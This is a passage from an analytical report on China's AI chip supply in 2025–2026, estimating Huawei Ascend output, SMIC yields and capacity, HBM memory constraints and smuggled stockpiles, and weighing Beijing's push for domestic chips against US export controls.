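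Yu did not report the hours involved, but the labour cost per chip is lower for companies with more chips. Suppose ten engineers, each costing 1 million yuan a year, spend three months moving a model to Ascend, for a total of 2.5 million yuan ($350,000). For a company with 10,000 chips, that is a trivial 250 yuan per chip. For an owner of 16 chips, it is more than 150,000 yuan per chip, probably more than the chip itself costs. A domestic chip can therefore be a reasonable purchase for ByteDance but a poor one for a small local computing centre or a bank.

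### Why inference moved first

Huawei's chips have a lot of computing power relative to their memory bandwidth, so their specifications suit training better than inference. Chinese companies nevertheless moved inference to domestic chips before training, which must be mainly because of software and reliability.

During training, a fault in one chip can stop thousands of others. Even Nvidia's chips fail often at that scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, an inference server with 16 chips would be interrupted about once every four months. When an inference server fails, users lose a few answers and can request them again from another server, while a failed training run has to return to its last saved state.

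Small errors are also easier to catch in inference. The company already has a finished model and can check that the Ascend version gives the same answers, as Huawei did with its 16 tests. Training teams have no finished model to compare with, so a slight error in one operator can spoil weeks of work before anyone notices. They also have to repeat the adaptation whenever they change their code.

The timing of Beijing's guidance made it harder to follow, even for inference. Companies that officials steered away from the H20 in August 2025 had to adapt their models with the software available then, more than a year before DeepSeek released code that would have done part of the work.

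## How many AI chips Chinese suppliers can make

On the best available estimate, Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, though it could sell more. Chinese factories can probably supply enough processors, but they make far too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory. When Beijing tells companies to prefer domestic chips, the queue of buyers grows first, and any increase in supply comes later.

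### From design to finished chip

Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head design AI chips but rely mostly on other companies to make them. A foundry prints the circuits its customers design onto silicon wafers, then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. SMIC is China's most advanced foundry. Memory makers stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China's largest memory maker is CXMT. A packaging company then connects the processor dies and the HBM on a base containing thousands of tiny wires.

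Foundries label their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre processes or better.

| Stage | Suppliers to Chinese designers | Main US restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor dies made in China | SMIC | Advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits |
| Processor dies made abroad | TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea | Powerful AI chips for Chinese customers |
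| HBM | CXMT and the smaller XMC; old or smuggled Korean stock | Foreign HBM and some manufacturing tools |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Few, since China can still import many of the tools |

Without the best lithography machines, SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more dies. Epoch AI, an American research group, expects this to hold SMIC at roughly a 5-nanometre level until at least 2030. Controls on other equipment have more gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or never, and that Chinese companies use the delay to stock up.

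Huawei also stocked up on parts, including more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that it got from TSMC in violation of US controls. Washington announced limits on HBM on 2 December 2024 but gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time. Patel and colleagues put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei's strong sales in 2025 therefore depended heavily on foreign parts that it cannot easily replace.

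### From wafers to chips

Annual output depends on how many wafers a factory starts, how many dies fit on each wafer and what share of the dies work (the yield). Huawei's Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each. About 143 such dies fit on a 12-inch wafer, excluding incomplete ones at the edge.

A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. If defects land at random, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. SMIC keeps its yields secret. For illustration, Epoch AI assumed that 70% of dies work for a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate about 35% of the Ascend 950's dies would work.

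| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Wafers started for the Ascend 950 (assumed) | 10,000 a month, or 120,000 a year |
| Working dies per wafer, at 35% of 143 | 50 |
| Working dies per year | 6 million |
| Pairs of dies | 3 million |
| Finished chips, if 80% survive packaging (assumed) | 2.4 million |

Ten thousand wafers a month would be about a sixth of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, which Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated at 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better.

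Yield greatly affects output. TrendForce estimates that only about 20% of dies work on SMIC's newer N+3 and N+4 processes, and Epoch AI believes that Huawei uses N+3 for the 950. At 20%, the same wafers would produce 1.4 million chips. Die size matters as much. The 910C's two dies measure about 665 square millimetres each, so at the defect rate in the example a wafer would provide only 7 working pairs, compared with 25 for the 950. This is probably why Huawei made the new dies smaller.

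Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Even if SMIC had responded to Beijing's August 2025 guidance by immediately starting more wafers, the extra chips would not have been ready until about April 2026.

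The example leaves out memory. The 950DT, the version of the chip with HBM, needs four stacks, so 3 million pairs of dies would need 12 million. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Huawei could make by calculating how many each source of memory could equip and adding up the results.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
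| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

These figures vary in quality. The largest, for the 950PR, comes from Huawei's reported shipping plan, which Epoch AI checked only against CXMT's ability to supply the memory. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors. But the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. It is also consistent with IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei cards in the first half of the year, if Huawei ships about 930,000 in the second half.

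Earlier forecasts were lower. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei then used it in half of its 2026 chips. Excluding the 950PR, Epoch AI's figure is 750,000, so the two figures are fairly close for chips with HBM.

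The same month, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*. Epoch AI's mix would need about 3 million dies. Either Huawei raised its plans considerably or one of the figures is wrong.

There is less evidence about the other chipmakers. Cambricon planned to make about 500,000 chips in 2026, up from roughly 142,000 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*, which cites Bloomberg. It will probably miss that target by a wide margin. IDC counted at most 100,000 Cambricon cards in the first half of 2026, so the company would have to ship at least 400,000 in the second half to reach it. DIGITIMES forecast 2.1 million high-end chips from all Chinese companies. Subtracting Huawei's 1.5 million leaves about 600,000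 for the others, although the two estimates may not count the same products.

### Memory or SMIC

For Huawei, memory is the tighter limit. CXMT and XMC can supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 for only a tenth of the chips in the worked example. Beijing seems to agree that memory is the tighter limit. In trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

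Smaller chipmakers may run into SMIC's limits first. TechRadar reported that Cambricon's yield was only about 20%, so it needs more wafers to produce the same number of working chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* points out that it also competes for wafers with Huawei, whose phone processors use the same family of processes. TrendForce describes a shortage of capacity on N+2, SMIC's most reliable advanced process, because Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Huawei all want it. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would have plenty of capacity. Both can be right, because SMIC would have to meet the full demand for AI chips by taking wafers from phone chips, which are smaller and more profitable to make.

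Memory will probably limit Huawei for several more years. Its 2026 output comes to about 880,000 "H100 equivalents", Epoch AI's measure of how many Nvidia H100s would have the same arithmetic speed. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total output for the year. Stocks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are due to run out in 2026, so Huawei's output could fall before it rises again, unless it finds more smuggled HBM or keeps making chips with slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, it would make just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028. Morgan Stanley is much more optimistic and expects China to meet 68% of its own demand for AI chips in 2027.

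### Signs of shortage in late 2026

In September 2026 Huawei said it could not meet all Chinese demand for AI chips and was limiting foreign sales, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), which cites Reuters. The shortage was probably real, since a company normally has little reason to admit one to customers.

A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues in November that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year. SMIC itself reported 97.3% for the third quarter, up from 93.7% in the second, according to Yicai's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026).

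That percentage covers the whole company, so it is a poor measure of the lines that make AI processors. SMIC reported a monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers, measured in 8-inch equivalents. The 60,000 advanced wafers in Patel and colleagues' estimate would be about 12% of that when converted to the same measure. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the record quarter to chips that support AI systems, such as controllers and specialty memory, not to AI processors. He said the industry expected 2027 to be very tight and the shortage to last until at least the middle of 2028.

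DeepSeek's wait is probably for one very large order. Bloomberg reported in September that the company planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference, and that delivering them all might take over a year, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). That number is half of Epoch AI's estimate for all 950DTs in 2026. The first chips could arrive much sooner. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

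The supply of processors from abroad also shrank in November. TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Until then, TSMC could test a Chinese company's design and make the chip if it was weak enough to fall outside US controls. Rules that took effect on 19 November treat affected designs as controlled unless an exception applies. Chinese customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but without HBM or advanced packaging.

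A separate source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that day. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, so nobody outside the industry knows how many "domestic" AI chips were made in Taiwan. Losing access to that process will mostly affect supply in 2027.

The suspension's indirect effect could be larger. It also threatens phone, television and car chips, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). Xiaomi and Oppo have had phone processors made at TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. If such designers have to move to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei and Cambricon for the same production lines.

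### Does guaranteed demand pay for itself?

Supporters of Beijing's approach argue that reliable customers give chipmakers the money to expand and the practice to improve. Chipmakers are now getting that money. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*). SMIC's net profit nearly tripled to $479 million in the second quarter of 2026, and the company told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

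Chinese suppliers also show signs of learning. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six programming tools. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies hardware and DeepSeek's demanding work shows where the software needs improvement. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, industry observers called the move to domestic chips irreversible and predicted much greater breakthroughs within three years.

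It is unclear how much Beijing's guidance contributed to this. James attributes SMIC's captive market to American sanctions. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, before Beijing's orders and advice of 2025. Once Huawei had more customer orders than it could fill, further demand could not raise its output that year.

SMIC also had bigger problems than money. Its capital spending fell from $1.84 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.09 billion in the third. Zhao said that tight supply had made some equipment deliveries uncertain, though he still expected to complete the year's expansion. Rush orders had also led SMIC to start fewer wafers for engineering and development. If that continues, high demand could slow improvements in yields, even though the revenue it brings is supposed to fund them.

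Critics argue that pushing AI companies towards scarce, weaker chips slows them down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek researchers judged the Ascend 910C to be about 60% as good as an H100, compared with 90% in Huawei's own inference tests. Epoch AI found that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting its V4-Pro service, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers.

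Quotas can make a shortage worse by sending chips to buyers who don't use them. While Huawei's supply is fixed, each Ascend chip that sits idle in a local computing centre makes DeepSeek or ByteDance wait longer. This extra delay comes from Beijing's policy alone, and it would disappear if the local centre rented its spare capacity to companies that need it.

### How much of the slowdown comes from US rules

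Tencent and Alibaba issued their warnings within days of the American rule on foreign data centres. Tencent said on 18 November 2026 that a future generation of its AI model, Hunyuan, could take longer to develop if the company had less access to advanced computing power. The next day Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Neither company blamed Beijing, but Chinese executives would have been reluctant to do so.

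A rough comparison supports their emphasis on Washington. If the rule stops only the growth that the Institute for Progress had projected in Chinese companies' rented capacity abroad, those companies lose 1.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. If it also ends existing rentals, they lose 2.8 million. The H200s that Beijing kept waiting in Hong Kong come to about 600,000 H100 equivalents, so Beijing accounts for 18% to 25% of the lost computing power. If Beijing is instead counted as blocking the full million H200s that US licences might have allowed, its share is at most 36%.

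The comparison leaves out the American limits on Chinese production. Including them would increase Washington's share. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM and all of China's advanced processor capacity. That is an extreme case, because it leaves no capacity for phones or other chipmakers, but even a fifth of that output would outnumber the 600,000 H200s.

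Beijing's share of the delays was larger before November 2026. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, and from May, China itself had blocked most of the H200s they lacked at home. The best-documented delay on Beijing's side came in 2025, when DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips.
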